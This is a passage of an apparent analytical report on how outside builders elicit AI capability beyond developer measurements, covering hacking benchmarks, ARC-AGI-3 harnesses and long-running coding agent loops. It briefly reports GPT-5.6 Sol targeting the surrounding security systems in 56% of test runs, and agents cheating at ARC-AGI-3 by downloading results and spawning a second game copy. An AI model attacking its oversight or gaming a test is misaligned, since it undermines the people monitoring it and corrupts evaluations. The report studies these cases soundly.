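Longer runs can also change which model is best for the money. XBOW tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. Ziegler reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (2026) that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 on XBOW's web benchmark, and 55% fewer when both models could read the website's source code. But Anthropic had said Mythos Preview would cost five times as much per token as an Opus model. When XBOW compared models by estimated running cost, Mythos Preview was not the best, and giving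 another model more time was often the better choice.

In CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Ziegler said that giving cheaper models more time had not worked half a year earlier, because open models got lost on long, complex tasks. Cheaper models have since become good enough to use the extra time. A developer that tests its model with a budget suited to an expensive one may miss this before release, while a security company that pays for tokens has a strong reason to look for it.

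Anthropic's own research found a large gain of this type in its models after they had been in use. CyberScoop reports that a group of agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that shared information found 266 using about 27 million. Finding almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities with about four times the tokens suggests that coordination helped as well as the extra tokens, though the totals don't show how serious the vulnerabilities were.

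### A newer checkpoint under the same name

Some apparent gains from elicitation come from a change in the model. Developers may give testers one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at a certain point in its training) and later replace it with another under the same name, as happened with Mythos Preview.

AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete a second simulated network, in 3 of 10. AISI explains that it had received a newer checkpoint and notes that large jumps in ability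 don't always need a new release.

Somebody who saw only the model's name and the two scores might have attributed the improvement to better elicitation by AISI. On the first network alone, the rise from 3 to 6 successes could easily be chance. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time. GPT-5.5 also rose from 2 successes to 3 between the two reports, with no mention of a new version. Epoch AI's index, which combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, is better evidence that the checkpoint mattered. On that index, the early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, while the April version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

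The same problem could have affected XBOW's test of Mythos Preview. Anthropic invited XBOW to test the model about two months before XBOW published its results on 12 May. The invitation therefore came before the April version went to customers, and Ziegler does not name the checkpoint XBOW tested.

Epoch AI also distinguishes the effect of a better model from the effect of higher spending. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies that maintain important software, the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations published rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits, so the organisations were probably searching much harder. Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already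 used other AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

If Epoch AI is right, earlier models could already find flaws, and their developers could have demonstrated this, but nobody had paid to use the ability on this scale. For exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, however, Epoch AI found a clear improvement in the model itself.

### Specialists before release

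XBOW's position changed after GPT-5. In *GPT-5.5*, Ziegler (2026) reports that XBOW was in a selected group that had about two weeks of early access to the model. On XBOW's benchmark, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of known flaws, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 did better without access to source code than GPT-5 did with it. In June, Ford (2026) announced in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that GPT-5.5 was now part of XBOW's commercial product.

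These are again comparisons between models on one company's platform, so they can't show whether XBOW got more out of GPT-5.5 than OpenAI did. The Mythos Preview test came closer, because a team of ten used the model in both Claude Code and XBOW's agents. Ziegler distinguishes between the two because tools and prompts affect the results. But the benchmark scores come from XBOW's agents, and he reports mainly the testers' impressions from interactive use.

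OpenAI's hacking ratings rose in the same period. Its GPT-5.3-Codex system card of February 2026 treated that model as High as a precaution, six months after GPT-5 had stayed below that level. Astra then reached Critical in September. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the rating partly on expert-led tests, which the account of GPT-5's hacking tests does not include. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access", a more realistic standard than performance in one fixed test.

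Irregular's tests of Astra were also more demanding than the ones it had run on GPT-5. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the 226 challenges on real software and hardware by predicted difficulty. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy ones, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Irregular's older kind of challenge could hardly have shown this, because Sol already succeeded 94% of the time in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws. Astra reached 100% in both. Astra was barely better than Sol at avoiding detection, at 52% compared with 51%.

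Early access should make a repeat of August 2025 less likely, because a specialist's result can now reach the developer before launch. Anthropic asked XBOW to help assess Mythos Preview, so XBOW's result could have influenced the company's decisions. Ziegler doesn't mention whether OpenAI used XBOW's findings in its rating of GPT-5.5.

Two weeks of early access, however, is probably too short to redesign a platform around a new model, as it was for METR. Ziegler left Claude Opus 4.7 out of one chart because it interacted unusually with XBOW's system, which made the statistic less meaningful. A specialist may therefore underestimate a new model at first and improve on its own result months later. Developers also choose who gets access, and a company whose business depends on new models has some reason to avoid embarrassing its suppliers, though none of the XBOW reports shows that XBOW did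 this.

Some surprises come from the developers' own tests. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI then built a test from its hardest tasks and added traps. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. XBOW would probably not have found this by testing the model on websites, because the behaviour appeared when agents faced extremely hard or impossible tasks.

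Access restrictions now also affect who can discover what a model can do. In an example from OpenAI, the default version of GPT-5.5 blocked a request to write a proof of concept for a published flaw, though vetted users could get one. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced hacking functions first to a small group of testers. A security start-up without such access could not do with Astra what XBOW did with GPT-5, so a gain that the invited specialists missed could stay hidden for longer.

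## ARC-AGI-3: an unfamiliar kind of task

Models trained on programming are familiar with websites and networks. ARC-AGI-3 instead consists of small computer games without instructions, which few customers would pay an agent to play. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness and 85.1% in a harness from the chip company NVIDIA, and other outsiders have come close to 100%. Most of that gain came from better memory and a command line, which OpenAI's own products already provide. No outsider has a verified score on the benchmark's secret games.

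### How the games and the score work

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. Each game shows a board of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can move in four directions, click on a cell, press an action key, undo a move or restart the level, but has to find out what these actions do and what the goal is. In one game, the player crosses a maze and disarms turrets. In another, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to use ghosts to hold switches open. People can solve all the games.

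The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished a level as the human baseline, h. If the agent finishes the level in a actions, its score for that level is

min((h/a)², 1.15).

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25% for it. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game, an agent that finishes only the first three levels can get at most 6/21, or 29%. Beating the baseline earns up to 115% on a level, which can make up for a slow level but can't raise a game's score above 100%.

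Because the formula squares the ratio, most people score well below 100% too. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The formula counts only moves in the game, so an agent loses no points for thinking, writing code or simulating moves. This gives a large advantage to a harness with a command line.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's paper, divides the games into a public set of 25 games (183 levels) for demonstration, a semi-private set of 55 games for testing commercial models, and a fully private set for a competition. The second set is semi-private because ARC Prize has to send its games to the developers' servers, though it requires the developers not to keep them. The public set leaves out some of the rules and mechanisms found in the private sets, so that builders can't easily tune an agent for those sets.

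A score on the public games can't be used in place of a score on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as harder and predicts higher scores on the semi-private ones. But in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones.

### A harness that forgot the model's reasoning

ARC Prize's original harness sent the model each board as text and gave it no tools. The model replied with an action and could add a short note. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and notes, but not the plans behind them.

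Leading models scored close to zero under these conditions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the semi-private games of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In 160 replays, ARC Prize found, among other failures, that the models identified what an action did but didn't turn this into a correct rule for the whole game. The harness may have contributed to this failure, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the rules again each time.

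In June, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to invite the model to write notes for later moves. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5% on the semi-private games, a record at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models with the new prompt because it would have cost about $40,000, so their scores aren't quite comparable with later ones.

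### GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished much longer games such as Pokémon FireRed. In July 2026, OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that ChatGPT and Codex already use. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation between moves. The other, compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them when the conversation gets too long. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every move.

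Outsiders went much further. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

| Set-up | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | None | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, with reasoning kept and old messages summarised | None | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's NOOA | Python, long-term memory | 85.1% |
| Codex, asked to keep written notes on the rules | Command line, Python | 92.3% to 96.0% |
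| Codex, asked to build and check a program that simulates the game | Command line, Python, checking programs | 98.8% to 99.0% |

In NVIDIA's harness, the model acts by writing Python code. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler et al., 2026) describes the 50 lines of instructions added for ARC-AGI-3. The agent first writes a function that reduces the board to the few facts that matter, such as the player's position, and then a function that predicts how an action will change those facts. Before each group of actions, it records its prediction, and if the prediction is wrong, it corrects its program. Once the predictions are reliable, it can search for a solution inside its own program and play only the moves that work. It also stores what it has learned in a long-term memory.

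NVIDIA tested parts of this design with GPT-5.5, which scored 50.2% with the full harness. Replacing the long-term memory with ordinary text files lowered the score to 38.4%, and replacing the instructions with simpler ones lowered it to 41.7%. NVIDIA ran each version once on each game, so chance may account for some of these differences.

Furgale and colleagues calculate that their harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1%, a factor of 6.4. They call this comparison only indicative because the budgets differed. OpenAI's 38.3% is a fairer starting point, which makes the outside harness's gain 46.8 points. But OpenAI's run had no tools, while the agent in NVIDIA's harness could write and run programs. OpenAI did not publish a score for Codex, its best product for this kind of work.

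### How far Codex gets

Rodionov (2026), an outside researcher, supplied most of the missing comparison in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* by running Codex on the public games with four levels of extra demands. A small control program started each game, restarted lost game levels and sent Codex fixed prompts, but Codex chose all the ordinary moves.

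In the simplest version, Codex only had to keep a written description of the game's rules, though it could write short programs at any time. In the next version, it also had to maintain a program that simulates the game, which Rodionov calls an executable world model. A third version added repeated requests to simplify that program. In the most demanding version, Codex received templates and checking programs, along with instructions to make its simulation reproduce every recorded board exactly.

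The table compares the simplest version with the most demanding one. The tokens column shows the most demanding version's token use, weighted by price, as a multiple of the simplest version's.

| Model and reasoning effort | Written notes only | Checked simulation | Difference | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 39.2% | +5.0 | 1.8× |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 53.7% | +13.1 | 2.1× |
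| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 65.6% | +6.8 | 3.2× |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 74.8% | +2.3 | 3.3× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | 99.0% | +6.6 | 2.8× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | 98.8% | +2.8 | 3.4× |

The checked simulation scored higher in all six comparisons, which would happen about once in 64 tries if the two versions were equally good. But Rodionov ran each game only once per setting, so the size of any single difference is uncertain. The intermediate versions didn't help consistently. With GPT-5.5, requiring a simulation without supplying checks lowered the score by 7.7 points at high effort and 2.8 points at extra-high effort. A better model made a much larger difference than any of these requirements. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34% for GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73% for GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort.

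For GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the gain over the official harness came from Codex with written notes, which scored 54 to 58 points above OpenAI's own 38.3%. Adding the checked simulation gained only 3 to 7 more points and used three times as many tokens. With notes alone, the model at maximum effort finished all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It evidently applied its programming habits to the games once it had a place to write and run code.

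The gain from outside work therefore depends on which score counts as OpenAI's best. If it is the 38.3% that OpenAI published, Rodionov's best result is 60.7 points higher. If Codex with written notes counts as OpenAI's harness, the gain is 3.0 points. The smaller figure better measures what specialists added to OpenAI's product, though even the simplest version was not unmodified Codex. Rodionov prompted it to look for the game's rules, analyse lost levels and reconsider its approach after many failed moves. OpenAI could have run a similar test in July, but there is no sign that it did.

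### A log file worth 17 points

A plain coding agent did much worse in another study. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 in Codex the current board, a workspace for its own notes and at most 500 actions per game. The agent averaged 24.0% on the public games over five runs. Rodionov had got 58.9% from the same model in Codex, also at high reasoning effort.

Fox and colleagues then added only a text file in which their harness records each action, the agent's plan and the resulting board. The agent searches this log with ordinary command-line tools or short Python programs. The score rose to 41.2%, with a prompt of only about 30 lines and no subagents. The log can grow to more than 300,000 lines, far too long for the model to read in full, so the agent retrieves only the parts it needs. For example, it might look up every move that finished a level, or replay all past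 moves through its own simulation to find a mistake.

The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't reveal the rules. In one, the agent steers two blocks through a maze at once. With the log, it wrote a simulation of the game, searched for routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, it averaged 34.2%. In games where the board shows nearly everything, the agent did about equally well with or without the log.

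The comparison is fairly clean because the model, the product and the limit on actions were the same. The 17-point difference is well outside the margins of error, which were 3.5 points with the log and 2.0 without it. Access to programming tools mattered as much as the log. When Fox and colleagues gave the agent the log but allowed it only to read files, it scored 23.1%. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and tools for writing and editing files to 41.2%.

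The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The human baselines for the 25 public games total 17,135 actions, or about 685 per game, so an agent limited to 500 would often run out before finishing, even if it played as efficiently as people do. Rodionov allowed 1,500 actions per level. When Fox and colleagues rescored Rodionov's earlier harness under their own conditions, its score fell from 58.1% to 45.1%. A similar drop would take Codex with written notes from 58.9% to about 46%. The game program that Rodionov gave Codex also saved past boards to files, so even his simplest version had something much like the log.

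With GPT-5.5, Codex had a weakness on these games that outsiders fixed with a text file and a short prompt. Rodionov's earlier and more elaborate harness scored only four points more than PRO-LONG under the same limit, and used 5.8 times as many tokens. Fox and colleagues improved scores by 15.7 to 21.0 points with all three models they compared this way (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5), so the weakness was not limited to OpenAI's software. They did not report an ARC-AGI-3 comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it isn't known whether the log would help a newer model as much.

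### Claude Opus 5: 30% on one set, 99.95% on the other

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), published on 24 July, reports that the model scored 30.16% on the semi-private games in the official harness, a record at the time. ARC Prize had little time for the test and ran the model only at high reasoning effort, at least one step below its maximum.

Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source software for building agents, later got 99.95% from Opus 5 on the public games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* presents the gap between this score and Opus 5's earlier 30.2% as intelligence that goes unused without a harness. But the 30.2% is from the semi-private games, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* made the same kind of mistake when it compared OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with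 Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. The closest comparison on the public games is the number of games completed. In the official harness, Opus 5 completed five that no model had completed before, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* puts the number that any model had completed by then at six of 25. Opus 5 therefore completed five or six public games in the official harness and all 25 in the Strands harness.

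The Strands harness uses the log from PRO-LONG. It writes the current board to one file and adds it to the full history in another. The agent searches the history, runs scripts to test its ideas and writes a list of moves to a third file. The harness plays those moves, records the results and calls the agent again. The published code creates a new agent for each list of moves, so the agent depends on the log and its own saved files to remember the game. Over the 25 games, the agent wrote 734 scripts.

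Strands Agents describes this as the same minimal harness that its customers use in their products. The general software may be the same, but the log, the game files and the prompt format come from a research project on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody has published a score for Opus 5 in Claude Code without the log, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from Claude Code and how much from the additions. Fox and colleagues also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, and their results suggest that both contributions would be large. Fable 5 with the log reached 94.6% in a single run with up to 2,000 actions per game.

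### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games

GPT-6 Astra is the only one of these models with two official scores on the semi-private games. By the time OpenAI released it in September, ARC Prize had two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's features for managing context. For Astra, these keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations, the two settings OpenAI had recommended in July.

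ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort. Four of them appear here, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
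| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best score in each harness, but those scores come from different levels of effort. The gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. The Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper at every level. It kept Astra's reasoning, so Astra needed hardly any extra effort to play well. In the Standard harness, Astra had to decide at each move what to write down, and it lost anything it left out.

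Neither harness gave Astra a command line, so this gain came entirely from how the software handled the model's memory. OpenAI had designed those memory features and offered them to all its customers, so the gain counts as the developer's. An outsider could raise the 99.9% score by at most 0.1 points. ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where the model wrote maze solvers, simulations of moving guards and small programming libraries for individual games, but gave no score for these runs.

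Astra's Standard score would have been a poor guide to what it could do on the same games with ordinary settings. Earlier models' official scores could be just as misleading, but ARC Prize hasn't rerun most of those models with their developers' features. Cost may be one reason, since ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000 and every Astra run cost more than that.

### The objection that builders tuned on public games

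Nearly everything outsiders have published concerns the public games. Builders could watch their agents fail on those games and adjust the harness until the agents passed. Rodionov (2026) says in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* that he developed his first harness mostly on one public game. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were also released after the games, so they may have been trained on them. Rodionov concludes only that GPT-5.6 Sol has come close to the maximum score on the public games, not that it would do as well on unseen ones.

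Agents can also cheat on public games. Earlier versions of Rodionov's harness had internet access and left clues to the game's name. In one run, GPT-5.5 apparently downloaded a public record of results for the game it was playing. In another, GPT-5.4 seems to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try out moves without using up actions. Rodionov threw out the results from these versions, removed the clues, and blocked general internet access and second copies of the game. NVIDIA also hid game names and found no leaks when it audited its runs. Strands Agents' announcement doesn't mention any such precautions.

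Builders have some good evidence that their harnesses are not just fitted to the 25 public games. Rodionov and Fox et al. each used the same prompts for all 25 games and wrote no solutions into them. Codex with written notes had few game-specific parts to tune, yet it came within a few points of the most elaborate harness. The log also helped on NetHack, a long dungeon game with randomly generated maps. Fox et al. had a GPT-5.6 agent play the same map five times in a row and took its best result. These best results averaged 24.5% on a scale of progress through the game with the log and 13.5% without it. The log is therefore useful beyond the public games, although NetHack is an old, well-documented game whose rules the model probably knew.

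Astra's results show that keeping a model's reasoning can produce a large gain on games the public hasn't seen. They don't show that a harness built by outsiders would produce a similar gain on those games. ARC Prize's descriptions of the public and unseen games don't help to predict this because they seem to conflict. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder in its testing policy, but Rodionov cites the benchmark's paper as describing them as an easier demonstration set.

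### Which harnesses the official board should allow

Some objections concern the official score instead. ARC Prize wanted a simple harness so that it could compare models on equal terms and see their weaknesses clearly. It also tested people without a code interpreter or a scratch pad, so an agent with both would not be taking the same test. OpenAI replied that every score also depends on the settings and the prompt, and that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. On this argument, the official harness tested GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions unlike those in its training or in the products that use it.

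The Decoder reports that the dispute was also about fairness between developers. ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, some of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in July came from how the models were tested.

Chollet answered that he rules out any harness that people have built for the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a developer offers to all its customers and did not create for ARC-AGI-3. Developers will therefore use different settings, which Chollet admits could make comparisons less equal, but he accepts this as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and costs. In September, ARC Prize adopted the Provider Adapter harness and decided to publish both scores.

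This rule allows OpenAI's two settings but not most of the outside harnesses. PRO-LONG's prompt includes a list of the colours and a note that games usually have a limit on steps. NVIDIA's agent has instructions for modelling grid games. Codex is a general product, but Rodionov's version came with prompts and a control program written for these games. A version of Codex without such help might qualify, though ARC Prize gives models no extra tools by default and says it would declare any exception.

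Chollet's rule against custom prompts and software makes sense for a benchmark of how well a model learns something new by itself. It is less suitable for finding out what people could do with a released model, because a specialist would start by writing that kind of prompt and software. A developer that looked only at the official leaderboard would have seen a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Codex could already play the public games better than most people.

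### No semi-private score from an outside harness

The evidence doesn't include a result from a third-party harness on the semi-private games. In late November 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed 12 outside entries for ARC-AGI-3, all for the public games, and two of ARC Prize's own. The outside builders reported their own scores, which ARC Prize doesn't normally check. These ranged from 12.3% to 100.0%, the highest from an agent called Tycho. The list doesn't consistently name the models used, so readers can't tell from it how much each harness added. One of ARC Prize's own entries, the general agent OpenClaw with memory and code tools, scored only 5.2%, so those tools alone don't guarantee a good result.

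Builders can submit outside systems for testing on the secret games, and several used this process for earlier versions of the benchmark. On ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize verified a score of 29.4% for a system by Jeremy Berman. Builders have to publish their code, use only commercially available models and supply a program that runs in under 12 hours for no more than $10,000. ARC Prize then chooses which entries to test. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts a result only if the public and semi-private scores are within 15 points of each other, which would rule out an agent that had learned only the public games.

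The time limit would exclude some of the strongest set-ups. Rodionov's longest game took 53 hours, although the typical one took about four and a half. NVIDIA's harness stopped after two hours per game and could play many games at once. It cost about $13 per game with GPT-5.6 Sol, so all 55 semi-private games would cost roughly $730. Price is therefore unlikely to have prevented the test.

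## Loops and agent teams that users built on released coding agents

Most users of coding agents want to finish a piece of software, unlike people who build harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, who want to raise a score. From mid-2025, some of these users got agents to work for hours or days without supervision, first by restarting one agent in a loop and later by running dozens or hundreds together. Anthropic and OpenAI added versions of the loop to their own products within about nine months. Anthropic's staff built two of the best-known later projects, apparently using models that outsiders did not yet have.

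### The Ralph loop

Coding agents tend to finish part of a large job, then report back and wait for the user to tell them to go on. Geoffrey Huntley, a programmer, got around this with one line of shell script that restarts the agent with the same prompt whenever it exits. He named the method after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*, and described it in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*.

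Each restart gives the model an empty context, so only what earlier rounds left on disk carries over. The prompt tells it to read the specifications and a to-do list, pick the most important item, do that, test it, update the list and save the change. Huntley normally allows one item per round because he finds that results get worse as the context fills up. To save space in its context, the main agent hands searches to subagents, up to 500 of them in one of his prompts. Only one subagent may run the build and the tests.

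Huntley rewrote the prompt whenever he saw a recurring fault. The agent sometimes searched the code, missed an existing function and wrote it a second time, so he told it not to assume anything was missing. Claude also tended to write placeholder functions, so he forbade them in capital letters. He had the agent write down why each test existed, because in later rounds it wouldn't have that reasoning and might delete the test. The loop also needs automatic checks, such as a compiler or a type checker, that quickly reject bad code.

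Huntley used this method to build CURSED, a new programming language, and the model could then write programs in CURSED although its training data contained none. He sometimes woke up to code that didn't compile, and it took him a month to notice that his specification defined one keyword in two conflicting ways. He expects the method to get a new project about 90% of the way, but would not use it on existing code. He insists that an experienced engineer has to guide it.

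### From a shell script to a product feature

*A Brief History of Ralph* (2026) is a first-hand chronology by Dex, who writes for the coding-tool company HumanLayer. Dex first heard Huntley present the method at a meetup of about 15 people on 19 June 2025. Huntley published his post in July. The script in it originally ran Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, and now runs Claude Code.

Dex's own results were mixed. One loop wrote the specifications for a productivity app and another built the app from them, but the output was poor because the specifications were wrong and Dex hadn't read them. A six-hour loop tidied up a company's interface code. Colleagues liked the result, but it soon conflicted with other people's changes, and nobody merged it.

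Dex places Anthropic's official plugin in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page, the plugin stops the agent from ending its session and feeds it the same prompt again until it outputs an agreed phrase or reaches a maximum number of rounds. The page lists 196,527 installs. Dex found that the plugin failed for obscure reasons unless the user switched off Claude Code's permission checks. In *Ralph*, a replacement published in January 2026, the user dial481 blames an August 2025 security patch that blocked multi-line commands like those in the plugin's own files. Either Anthropic released the plugin without noticing the conflict, or the plugin is older than Dex's account suggests.

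Dex's more basic objection, which Huntley seems to share, was that the plugin keeps the same session going, so the context keeps filling up. For Dex, the point of Ralph was to split the work into small pieces, each with its own context, and running forever was incidental.

OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex on 30 April 2026. The software developer Simon Willison called the command OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. The user sets a goal, and Codex keeps working until it judges the goal met or uses up its token budget (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). The feature seems to consist mainly of two prompts that Codex inserts at the end of a turn. Vaughan (2026), in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem*, dates the command's general release to 21 May and warns that the longer an agent runs unsupervised, the harder it is to check what it did.

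OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a loop that, unlike Huntley's, continues in the same conversation, so Codex keeps the files it has read and the reasoning it has built up. Codex has to compare the goal with test results, logs or other evidence before it can declare success. If it uses no tools in a turn, it doesn't start another automatically, which prevents it from looping without doing anything. In OpenAI's example, Codex tried to reproduce a finance paper on hedging with neural networks. It rebuilt much of the work but reported that an exact copy was impossible because the paper's random seeds and trained models had not been published.

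Both companies therefore adopted the part that keeps the agent going and left out the fresh start. None of these accounts includes a test of whether the fresh start matters. The closest evidence is the MLE-bench study described earlier, in which a single 24-hour session with a short prompt to continue did better than starting from scratch each time. The comparison is inexact because Ralph discards the conversation but keeps the files.

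### Cursor's teams of agents

In January 2026 Cursor went from one agent to hundreds. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes two designs that failed and a third that worked.

Cursor at first gave all the agents the same role and had them claim tasks in a shared file, with a lock so that no two could take the same one. Agents held locks too long or never released them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that an agent's write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

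In the third design, planners explore the code and create tasks, and each worker carries out one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh, much as in Ralph. Cursor also tried an extra agent for quality control and merging, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

Cursor used this system to build a web browser from scratch. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Plushcap's summary of Cursor's follow-up post, says a single agent had failed at the same task. This is the closest any of these projects came to having a control, but the single agent probably used far fewer tokens.

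The browser is also hard to judge because Lin shows a screenshot and links to the code but gives no pass rate on any test of web standards. A critic in FeedBagel's *Analysis of Cursor's Claims About Long-Running Autonomous Coding Agents* objected that the post implied success without evidence. Cursor's other projects are easier to assess. In one, agents moved Cursor's own code to a different interface framework over three weeks. The new code passed early automatic checks but still needed careful review. Another project made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor merged that code into its product.

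Lin found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed focused during very long tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. GPT-5.2 also planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding. Cursor now chooses a model for each role. Outsiders have an advantage over developers here, since Anthropic is unlikely to ship a Claude Code that uses GPT-5.2 as its planner.

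### A C compiler from 16 Claude agents

Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who got the high CORE-Bench score with Opus 4.5, tried a simpler kind of team. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (5 February 2026), he explains that he used a Ralph-style loop because Claude Code by itself would eventually stop and wait for a person. He ran 16 copies of Opus 4.6 in separate containers, each restarting with a fresh context after every session. The agents had no leader, and each claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared code repository.

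Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in Rust for just under $20,000. It can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access, but the model had very likely seen the source code of other compilers in training.

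Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. The test programs save the details to a file and print only a few lines, to avoid filling the agents' context. Agents can't judge elapsed time and would spend hours on full test runs, so he added a quick option that runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

Sixteen agents worked well while they had hundreds of separate failing tests to divide among themselves. They got stuck on compiling the Linux kernel, which is effectively one big task, so every agent found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the selected files, so each agent could work on different bugs.

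The agents never managed to write a part that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still faulty. The compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

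Carlini had given every model in the Claude 4 series the same project. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. He doesn't mention whether he used the same harness each time, but it seems unlikely that a loop alone would have enabled Opus 4.5 to write a compiler that could compile Linux.

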